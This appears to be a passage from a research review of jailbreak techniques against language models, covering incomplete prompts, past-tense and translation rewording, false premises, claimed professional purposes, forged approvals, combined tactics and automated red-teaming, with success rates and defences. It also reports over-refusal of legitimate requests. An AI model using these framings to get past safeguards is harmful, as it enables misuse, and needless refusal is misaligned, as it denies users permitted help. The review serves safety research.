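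High divergence late in an answer doesn't prove that a model will abandon a harmful answer it has started, either. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small base models partly on harmless requests that look harmful, with answers that separate the safe readings from the unsafe ones. Using Qi and colleagues' measure, they found that these models stayed further from their base models after the first five tokens than the developers' own chat versions did. But they measured this on refusals of harmless requests, so the high divergence may only mean that the trained model would abandon an unnecessary refusal, which is a different skill from abandoning a harmful answer. In a separate test, the training maintained or improved the models' resistance to supplied openings.

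### Prompts that stop mid-sentence

An attacker who can't write the target's answer can still leave the question unfinished. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, replaced the question mark in 210 harmful questions with a comma and added one of nine kinds of connecting phrase, so that the prompt stopped partway through a sentence. The rate of harmful answers rose from 26.4% for complete questions to 38.4% for unfinished ones. The gap was about the same under a stricter definition of harm, with rates of 13.8% and 25.0%.

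Phrases that introduce a method or a numbered step worked best. Phrases that signal a hypothetical or a correction led to safer answers than the complete question did, perhaps because a refusal can follow them more naturally. When models did refuse, they mostly finished the sentence first, so they could write something harmful before the refusal.

The effect depended heavily on formatting. Chat systems normally put markers around each message to show where the user's text ends and the answer begins. Leaving the question unfinished raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 32.9% to 57.9% without those markers, but only from 16.7% to 18.2% with them. With the markers, Llama seems to start a new text instead of finishing the user's sentence. The markers did not protect Qwen3 4B in the same way, and its rate rose from 42.4% to 65.5% with them in place.

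Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn to refuse in the middle of a sentence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts, each followed by an immediate refusal. Each prompt ended with a bare comma, a phrase that introduces an example, or a phrase that introduces a method. They kept the other kinds of ending out of training to use as test tactics.

Of the three endings used in training, only the method phrase became much less effective. Of the held-out endings, the numbered step also became less effective, but most of the others became more effective, with higher success rates and later refusals. These changes were small. The researchers concluded that the model had learned surface patterns. They suggest that phrases introducing a method are distinctive enough to serve as a warning sign, whereas phrases introducing an example are too common in harmless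 text.

The tuned model improved more on complete questions than on unfinished ones, although its training included only unfinished prompts. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model merely learned to spot a phrase, which wouldn't make it refuse complete questions more often. Training may have made it more likely to refuse in general without overcoming its tendency to finish a sentence first. These results come from one small fine-tuning run on an 8-billion-parameter model. When the researchers trained Qwen3 4B in the same way, attacks on it succeeded more often, possibly because that model usually reinterprets a harmful request safely instead of refusing it outright.

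Changing the models' activations gave some support to the idea that finishing the sentence matters. Kim and colleagues found neurons in Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B that were most active at the ends of sentences. Doubling the activity of these neurons produced more immediate refusals, but quadrupling it produced unrelated text.

### Whether the model still recognizes the harm

A model might continue a harmful answer because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm and continues anyway. Training would have to fix a different problem in each case. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found good evidence for the second explanation.

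Their method periodically reinserts the markers that normally open the assistant's answer while the model is still answering, then lets the model write up to 20 more tokens on a separate branch. If the branch contains a refusal, the method stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the branch and the original answer continues. The method doesn't change the model's weights.

With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already written, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time without the markers and between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time with them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens without the markers, but more than 95% of the time with them, even after 500 tokens.

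The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at the inserted markers. Across several model families, it separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, and it still worked 2,500 tokens into an answer. Activations at the last ordinary token were much less informative. The markers couldn't fully restore refusals in some models, such as a small DeepSeek model, but the classifier still caught nearly all the harmful conversations there.

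The classifier is the weaker evidence that the model recognizes the harm. The harmful text is already present by that stage, and a trained classifier can find information in the activations that the model never uses. The restored refusals are stronger evidence because the same model, with the same weights, refuses to continue its own answer. But the markers also return the model to the position where safety training taught it to refuse. The result therefore also supports the shallow-alignment account, in which the model can still detect the harm but mainly acts on it at the start of an answer.

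This also helps explain why disguised prompts work. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations just after the prompt did not clearly separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, but the separation improved as the answer went on. Consistent with this, Chowdhury and colleagues found that in role-play the signal of harm had become weak by the time the answer began. For some attacks, the clearest evidence of harm may appear only after the model has started to help. Checking for it during the answer cut the success rate of four automated attacks on Gemma 2 9B, including PAIR and AutoDAN, from more than 50% to 2%. A few harmful tokens can still reach the user before the check, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the check.

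### Whether reasoning first removes the weakness

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so in principle it can decide whether to refuse before an agreeable opening to the answer has any effect.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested whether the reasoning affects refusal. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed much more than answers that shared only the prompt. The chain therefore affects whether the model refuses, at least on prompts where the outcome varies.

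The researchers then took a sample of prompts on which different chains led to opposite outcomes and regenerated the rest of each chain from successive sentences. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. In one example with two otherwise very similar first sentences, the model complied almost every time when the sentence treated the harmful question as its own problem to work out, but never when the sentence noted that someone else was asking. A Qwen model that had learned from the same larger model showed nearly the same split.

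That looks like shallow alignment moved to the start of the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the decision formed more gradually over the chain of reasoning. Imitation may have taught the smaller model what reasoning about a refusal looks like without teaching it to weigh the request. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show that the training method caused the difference.

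Reasoning can also fail just before the answer begins. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks a refusal signal in the activations of reasoning models. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the signal dropped sharply over the last few tokens of reasoning. Models that did better showed little or no drop, and in some the signal grew stronger as the reasoning ended.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a few early words can settle an answer. It trains a model to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then its reply. In one version of the training, the reward depends on whether the decision matches the known nature of the conversation, so that version needs no judge. Across five tests of multi-turn attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from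 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B.

The researchers measured how far the trained model diverged from an untrained one given the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and then faded. They also replaced the decision to see whether it controlled the reply. A forced refusal made even the untrained models completely safe. Forced compliance made the untrained models mostly unsafe, while the trained ones remained much safer, so training had changed more than the choice of one word. When the researchers left the decision out of training but kept the assessment, Llama did worse against jailbreaks written by people than with no defence. Leaving out the assessment did much less damage.

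The protection was still shallow after the decision to refuse. When the researchers forced a refusal and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply, the models without this training lost most of their protection after a handful of tokens. Training made the decline gradual in Llama, but Qwen3 performed about as it had before the training. Both models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. On one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, over-refusal rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3. On another set, it rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3.

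In these experiments, reasoning mostly moves the weakness from the first words of the answer to the model's reasoning or its decision. This still helps, because a user of a hosted chat service normally can't write into either. But a prompt can influence both, and Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models mistook fake reasoning in a prompt for their own. Ma and colleagues tested their defence on scripted conversations, so it is not yet clear how well the decision would hold up against an attacker that adapts to it.

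## False premises and claimed purposes

An attacker can also lie about the facts behind a request. A question may assume something false, or the attacker may lie about who they are and why they are asking. When the model works as an agent, the attacker can forge a record showing that a person with authority has approved an action.

A model needs different evidence to catch each kind of lie. It can compare a false assumption with what it learned in pretraining. It usually can't check a claim about the user, because it sees only what the user types. It can't verify an approval from the text alone, but a real approval is often recorded elsewhere, such as in a payments system that the agent could check.

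### Questions that assume something false

Li and colleagues used their investigator models to make Llama 3.1 8B endorse common misconceptions. They built 3,600 targets from the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which popular beliefs are often mistaken. One model first wrote an answer that supported the misconception, and another then wrote a prompt likely to produce that answer. Llama 3.1 8B also judged the results.

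Within 25 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 85.2% of the targets. It had already reached 81.7% before any training that rewarded success, so misleading this model took little optimization. Li and colleagues compared the attacker with its own earlier stages rather than with plain questions asked 25 times, so the attacker's prompts may explain less of its success than the 85.2% suggests.

The successful prompts didn't always contain a false premise. To elicit the belief that the colour red angers bulls, the attacker asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull. The question contained nothing false, and Llama brought up the colour of the cape by itself. In another example, the attacker wrote as someone who had just been bitten by a vampire, and Llama continued the story. The judge counted this as endorsing the belief that vampire bites turn people into vampires, but it is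 closer to role-play than to a factual error. The 85% therefore measures how easily a prompt can lead a small model to repeat a misconception, which is broader than accepting a false premise.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tests false premises more directly. It uses about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appears in five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. When the claim is false, a model passes only if its answer disagrees with it.

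With reasoning turned on, models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to challenge false claims 26% to 42% of the time, and 37% to 70% of the time for the most insistent queries. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. These models were current in December 2025, so the failure rates may be lower for newer ones.

The most insistent queries also changed the task by asking for a one-sided article. A model that writes one may be following the instruction rather than accepting the premise, so the higher failure rates could partly reflect competing objectives. Reasoning may also help partly by making models more likely to reject claims in general. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B rejected 67.2% of false claims, up from 54.7% without it, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%.

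Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before supporting the claim. In 43%, the reasoning showed the model leaving out or misrepresenting evidence, and in about 12% it made evidence up.

A jailbreak can use a false premise, for instance that a dangerous procedure is routine. The model may well contain the information needed to recognize the premise as false, so training could in principle teach it to use that information. But both experiments measured misinformation rather than refusal, and a model that fails to correct a popular myth might still refuse a dangerous request.

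### What a claimed purpose is worth

When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed target, it put most of its requests inside a detailed narrative, which can easily include a reason for asking. Unlike an expert role given to the model, a claimed profession describes the user, and it may be true, since nurses, locksmiths and security engineers do ask about dangerous things for their work.

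How much weight the claim deserves depends on who else makes it. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask about some sensitive subject are malicious, and that 30% of honest askers and 3% of malicious ones mention a professional purpose. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who makes the claim is malicious is

(0.01 × 0.03) / (0.01 × 0.03 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. The claim cuts the risk to a tenth of what it was. Now suppose attackers learn that the claim works and start making it 90% of the time, while honest askers behave as before.

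| Out of 100,000 askers | Before attackers adapt | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest askers who claim a professional purpose | 29,700 | 29,700 |
| Malicious askers who claim one | 30 | 900 |
| Risk that a person who makes the claim is malicious | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Risk that a person who doesn't is malicious | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The same claim that used to lower the risk now almost triples it. A model trained on the first population would still lower its risk estimate in response to the claim, and would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 29. It would also rate people who give no reason as the riskier group, although they are now the safer one.

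Retraining on the second population would help only until attackers changed their habits again. If they claimed a profession as often as honest askers do, 30% of the time, the claim would carry no information. Even after attackers adapt, 33 honest professionals make the claim for every malicious asker who does, so a model that refused everyone who mentioned their job would mostly turn away honest people.

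Some evidence suggests that models have made this opposite mistake. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a sanctioned contest in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others.

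Students may have mentioned authorization mainly when a request sounded dangerous, which would produce the same gap. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims and resent the requests, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. That suggests the claim itself caused much of the difference. However, they describe rewording prompts that the models had refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try without changes. The published rates also imply that only about 6% of the prompts mentioned authorization.

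Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, or that the claims draw attention to how sensitive a request is. A skewed training set could produce the association with jailbreaks. If half the prompts in safety training were malicious and people claimed a purpose at the adapted rates above, a claimed purpose would raise the probability that a prompt was malicious from 50% to 75%. A model could learn this correctly from its training data and still badly overestimate the risk in a contest where nobody is malicious.

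### Forged records of authority

Wang and colleagues used PIMiner to find prompt-injection strategies, several of which involve forging an official procedure, a message from a trusted person or a history of approval.

A model has to consider where text came from to catch forged approvals. The software that runs an agent can mark which words came from a web page, and under the instruction hierarchy an approval found there carries no authority, however official it looks. A forged email in the user's inbox is harder to catch, because real approvals arrive there too. The agent would have to ask the user or check a record that the attacker can't edit.

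Models seem to give too much weight to signs of authority in what they read. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note reversed 45% to 88% of the answers that the model had otherwise got right. In the five open models, a tentative suggestion of the same wrong answer had the least effect and the verified source had the most, so the models were responding to the claimed authority as well as to the answer.

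In most of the models, the verified source also had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Kumar and Chopra tested whether the two kinds of deference rely on the same internal signal by finding a direction for each in the models' activations and removing it. In Qwen3.5 27B, removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with the user by 16.8. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the source by 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6. Two other open models showed a similar pattern, but in a fourth the two effects could not be separated.

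Training a model to be sceptical of users may therefore do little to protect it from forged sources. The experiment tested only trivia answers, so it doesn't show whether an agent would send money or delete a file because of a forged note. Developers also can't simply train models to distrust sources, since search results are often more recent than the model's training data.

### Does the model fail to refuse, or fail to know?

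There are two competing explanations for why false purposes get past safety training. One is that the training is shallow, and the model recognizes a harmful request but doesn't refuse it. The other is that the model lacks the information to tell whether a stated purpose is true, because an honest and a dishonest person can send exactly the same text.

The case that safety training is shallow rests largely on research into models' activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced refusal to one direction in the activations, and adding that direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harm separately from refusal, although researchers had often assumed that one direction represented both.

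Researchers compared a model's activations at two points: the last word fragment of the user's instruction, and the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's message. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for requests the model accepted. The first position seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

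To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is more convincing than the second, because a refusal signal should make the model answer "No", which is itself a way of refusing. When a reader raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may mostly encode refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

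Later research suggests the same. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that signals of harmfulness remained easier to separate than signals related to refusal during attacks spread over several turns. In the multilingual model examined in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the signal of harm peaked in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal grew towards the last layers and had a direction almost unrelated to that of the harm signal.

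The finding matters for false purposes because it seems to extend to persuasion. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues showed that an attacker could jailbreak models by rewriting harmful requests with ordinary persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or emotion. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on persuasion prompts that had already jailbroken Qwen2. It flagged 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. In most of these cases, then, Qwen2 still represented the request as harmful when it complied. In the remaining quarter, persuasion may have changed how Qwen2 represented the request, or the detector may have missed the signal.

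If the harm signal survives, developers could train the model to act on it. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability.

But this can't fix every request that claims a false purpose. When a nurse and a poisoner type the same words, the model computes the same activations and the same probabilities for every possible answer. More training can't teach the model to tell them apart unless it gets more information, such as a verified account or a record of earlier conversations. The persuasion prompts were a different problem, because those requests were harmful no matter who sent them or why.

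*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone can't show which explanation applies. The researchers tried to tell the two explanations apart using the model's activations, but withdrew the result because their method was unreliable.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took ambiguous requests that a model had answered unsafely, showed the model each request again without that answer, and asked how it should respond. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they counted the original failure as not recognizing the risk. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, they counted the failure as recognizing the risk but not acting on it.

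Both kinds of failure were common across the 20 models, but their proportions varied widely. GPT-5.4 more often recognized the risk and then gave unsafe details anyway. The test probably overstates how much the models recognized, because asking a model how to respond hints that the request may need care. Still, it is hard to blame missing information when the same model, given the same words, can answer that it should hold back.

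### Judging the answer instead of the asker

A developer can avoid some of these guesses about motive by asking what an answer would enable. In the table above, the people who make the claim include 990 honest askers for each malicious one, or 33 after attackers adapt. If an answer benefits each honest asker equally, it is worth giving as long as the harm from one malicious asker is less than 990 times that benefit, or 33 times after attackers adapt. A model can't detect which population it is dealing with, but it can reduce the harm by leaving out the most dangerous details.

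Yuan and colleagues describe how safe completions, the method OpenAI built into GPT-5, changed both the written policy and the reward. The policy on illicit behaviour used to depend on whether the user seemed to be asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited one, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

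GPT-5 withheld the technical values when asked the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full, and offered safer help instead, such as a list of specifications to request from a supplier. This answer is less useful to an honest technician than o3's because GPT-5 treats honest and dishonest askers alike.

In a test on about 9,000 prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use, GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new method. GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On a set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Neither comparison tested the models against an attacker that kept inventing new purposes until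 one worked.

Intent still matters under this policy. If a user openly says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. That rule makes sense, but a malicious user can get around it by not mentioning their intent.

An answer that leaves out details can still be unsafe, because it may reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Uppaal and colleagues wrote 115 sets of requests, each presenting the same task with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. On the ambiguous requests, the study's judge rated 58% of general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. Models may have chosen general answers for the riskiest requests, so these rates don't prove that the style of answer caused the difference. The judge's harm ratings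 were also less reliable on ambiguous requests than on clearly harmless or malicious ones.

The models' behaviour still depended on how a request was worded. Uppaal and colleagues tested five wordings of each ambiguous request, all with the same meaning and equally unclear about its purpose. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for only 53% of the requests. For another 25%, it answered some wordings safely and others unsafely.

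Judging the answer does even less to protect agents from forged approvals. A payment to a supplier contains no dangerous information. It can be routine or fraudulent depending on whether someone really approved it, so the agent has to verify the approval.

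## Rewording, translation and combined tactics

In the simplest rewordings, the attacker adds no false purpose and asks for the same thing in another tense, language or code. When a model refuses the plain version but answers the reworded one, the obvious explanation is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. In *From LLMs to MLLMs*, a survey of jailbreaks, Wang, Long and colleagues (2024) put encodings and rare languages in this category. However, comparing the two versions is a clean test of this explanation only if they mean the same thing, and rewording often changes the meaning slightly.

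### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did the same things in the past. They made 20 rewrites per request and counted a success if any of them got a harmful answer. The success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. Allowing 20 attempts raises these rates, but a single rewrite worked on 57% of the requests for GPT-4o.

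The 88% comes from GPT-4 as judge, while two other judges gave 65% and 73%. There is some reason to prefer the lower figures. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the study's judging method to 330 answers that various jailbreaks had drawn from GPT-4o mini, excluding plain refusals. Human labels showed that only about 40% of the answers it counted as successes fully answered the original request. *JailMeter* ran the method on GPT-4o mini rather than GPT-4, so the error rate may not carry over exactly.

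Requests reworded in the future tense succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less often than requests reworded in the past tense. If safety training had simply failed to cover anything except direct requests, both tenses should have worked equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. The second idea is reasonable as a partial explanation, since questions about how people once did something often have harmless answers. The past tense may therefore work partly by implying that the interest is historical.

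Results on OpenAI's o1-preview give this some support. The attack success rate was 78%, though many of the answers were generic and less useful to an attacker. In the successful cases, the model's reasoning summary often included an acknowledgment that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was historical.

Resistance to other attacks did not protect models much against past-tense requests. R2D2, which its developers had trained against GCG's strings, gave harmful answers to 98% of requests in the past tense, up from 23% of direct ones. GCG's strings worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 47% of the time and almost never on GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o gave harmful answers to past-tense requests more often than the older model did.

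Training on past-tense requests did help. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They varied how much ordinary conversation they mixed into the training data.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Success of past-tense rewrites | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
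| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training carried over to new requests, but the rise in over-refusal suggests that part of what the model learned was a general readiness to refuse. The experiment tested the model on new requests but not on new tactics, so it can't show whether the training helped against other rewordings. *ASGuard* (2025) describes a narrower repair that finds the attention heads involved in past-tense jailbreaks, some of which track grammatical tense, and adjusts their influence.

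### Tense in newer models

The weakness was still present at the end of 2025. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa, such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns. They phrased each request in several time frames in English and in Hausa, a language with relatively little training text, and tried each version once on each of three models. The table shows the share of safe answers.

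| Model and language | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 16.7% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1, Hausa | 15.0% | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 8.3% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hausa | 16.7% | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, English | 15.0% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Hausa | 21.7% | 48.3% | 76.7% |

The order is the same in every row, which is unlikely to be chance. But the models also gave unsafe answers to 60% of the present-tense requests, so they didn't reliably refuse many of these requests in any form. These included questions about cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters. Changing the time frame also changed more than the grammar, because a question about how people will do something in ten years invites speculation instead of instructions.

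Results differ for more familiar harmful requests. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (Hajizadeh, 2026) used 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and counted a success only if two judges agreed. A single past-tense rewrite worked 20% of the time on GPT-4o and 22% on GPT-4o mini. A more elaborate rewording, which presented the harm as a past event for an analyst to reconstruct, worked 58% and 52% of the time on the same models. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini refused it every time, and their refusals described the reconstruction as a disguise.

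That looks like the effect of training aimed at this kind of framing, and the effect did not extend far. Hajizadeh showed the two newer models a harmful reconstruction that GPT-4o had written, along with criticism and a false low score, and asked for a better version. GPT-5.4 mini complied 48% of the time and GPT-5 mini 52%. With the criticism alone, the rates were 85% and 55% on a smaller set of 20 requests. However, the models were improving a harmful answer already in the prompt, which is a little like continuation priming. The results may therefore reflect how a model behaves once someone has supplied a start more than how it responds to rewording.

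When Huang and colleagues re-tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, the methods generally worked less often on newer models. Some also did much worse than their inventors had reported, because repeated rewording had changed the request so much that the answer no longer served the original purpose. Image generators are still vulnerable to changes of tense, according to *PAST2HARM* (2026). With up to eight attempts, rewording requests in the past tense worked on 41% of requests to GPT-Image-2, and the future tense worked on 20%.

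### Translation

Translation used to be one of the easiest jailbreaks. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that it succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time with languages that have little training text and less than 15% of the time with widely used ones.

For most leading models, that gap has nearly closed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 mostly recent models in ten languages. The rate of unsafe answers was 24.5% in the languages with the least training text and 22.2% in those with the most, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the languages with the least text. Mistral Large 3's rate of unsafe answers was 8.8 percentage points higher in those languages, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 17.4 points higher.

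In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Khmer and Yoruba. To find out whether the models still represented the harm internally, the researchers took the direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in the widely used languages and applied it to the low-resource ones. It still separated the two groups well in most cases, but the harmful requests scored lower along this direction than they did in English.

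Suppose a model refuses any request with a harm score above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Khmer, they score about 4.5 and 1. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model refuses neither because both score below 5. To address this kind of problem, Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rare language to recalibrate a classifier, which then strengthened or removed the harm signal as the model answered. The difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Some harmful requests still got through even with the signal strengthened, so poor calibration was only part of the problem.

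What these models learned about harm generalized to the rare languages, but too weakly to trigger a refusal, so their mismatched generalization is partly a matter of degree.

Translation can also weaken an attack. Lee and colleagues took 1,235 English attacks, most of which used tactics such as role-play or disguise, and translated them into Korean. The average harm score of the answers fell by about 10 points out of 100. When they sent only the bare requests, without the tactics, the average difference between the languages almost vanished, and the five general-purpose open models complied slightly more often in Korean than in English. The attackers had refined their prompts in English against American models, and translation evidently removed some of what made the prompts work.

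### Combining tactics that fail alone

A model that resists every tactic it has encountered may still fail when two of them are combined. Shida and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm. They combined a request to contrast good and bad answers, an expert role, and a demand that the model rate its own answer.

| Elements used | Categories in which the attack succeeded |
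|---|---|
| Contrast alone | 1 of 7 (14.3%) |
| Contrast and expert role | 2 of 7 (28.6%) |
| Expert role and self-rating | 3 of 7 (42.9%) |
| Contrast and self-rating | 5 of 7 (71.4%) |
| All three | 5 of 7 (71.4%) |

The rise from 14.3% to 71.4% is a difference of four categories on one model. If we treat the categories as independent trials, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The comparison also doesn't include the expert role or the self-rating on its own, so we can't tell whether the model resisted each element separately. Adding the expert role to the other two elements made no difference.

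Shida and colleagues think the extra tasks overload the model's reasoning, leaving less of it for safety. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which a request for a bad example gives the model a reason to write one and the self-rating encourages it to finish. A useful control would add an equally demanding task unrelated to the harmful answer. If overload is the cause, that task should also make the attack work.

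Hajizadeh's experiment on GPT-4o is a better test because it also tried each tactic alone. Presenting the harm as a past event succeeded on 5% of requests, and so did the analyst role. Together they succeeded on 50%, compared with the roughly 10% expected if they had worked independently. There were only 20 requests, but the low end of the confidence interval is still 30%. The role seems to give the model a task that uses the premise. Other pairs had little effect, and the analyst role combined with an instruction to reason backwards never succeeded.

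Adding more tactics doesn't reliably make an attack stronger, and it is hard to predict from the individual tactics which combinations will matter. This is a problem for developers who train against one tactic at a time. The 35 tactics defined by hand in WildTeaming make 595 pairs and 6,545 sets of three. Those are far too many to cover one by one, so developers need resistance to single tactics to carry over to combinations.

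### What a planner chose against GPT-5

In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use an automated attacker against models that accept both text and images. They sorted 30 small tactics into six groups, covering structure, meaning and surface form for text and the same three for images. For every attack, a language model planner picks one tactic from each group, and the system counts these choices. Other models then write the text and draw the image.

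Against GPT-5, the planner's most common text tactic was changing the tense or linguistic form, which it selected 692 times. The next most common were wrapping the request in a metaphor from another field (421 times) and presenting it as a case analysis (367 times).

Changing the tense or form accounted for 73% of the selections in its group, but it had little competition. The planner had to choose one tactic from each group, and the counts in each text group add up to 947. Of the four alternatives to changing the tense or form, the two that involve encoding and character noise have no count, and a third has only five. In the structure group, four usable tactics split the 947 selections, so each has a smaller share. The 73% figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is especially weak against changes of tense.

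The success rates don't isolate the effect of tense either, because each rate is for the whole six-part combination in which a tactic appeared. Combinations that changed the tense or form succeeded 55.9% of the time, compared with an average of about 52% for all combinations, as implied by the counts. Combinations with a forced output format succeeded 69.5% of the time, but that tactic was selected only 262 times.

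The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using 50 requests about illegal activities. With only the structure and meaning tactics, the attack succeeded on 98% of them within ten attempts. Adding the surface-form tactics raised this to 100%, a difference of one request, and reduced the average number of attempts from 2.38 to 1.90. Choosing all the tactics at random still succeeded on 94%. The planner's preferences evidently saved some attempts, but a wide range of combinations worked against GPT-5. The counts show what this planner favored under these rules. For example, it chose an authoritative persona only twice, although Burzyński and colleagues' attackers repeatedly used expert roles against a different target.

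### Why encodings rarely appear

Attackers trained to write natural text seldom produce encodings or rare languages, in large part because of their reward. Suppose an encoded request and an ordinary English one are both 100 tokens long, and each token of the encoded one is ten times less probable as text. The whole encoded prompt is then 10^100 times less probable. If the attacker samples prompts by Bayes' rule, as in the formula from Li and colleagues, an encoding that always works would appear about 10^99 times less often than an English tactic that works one time in ten. In practice, the attacker would never sample the encoding, even against a very weak target.

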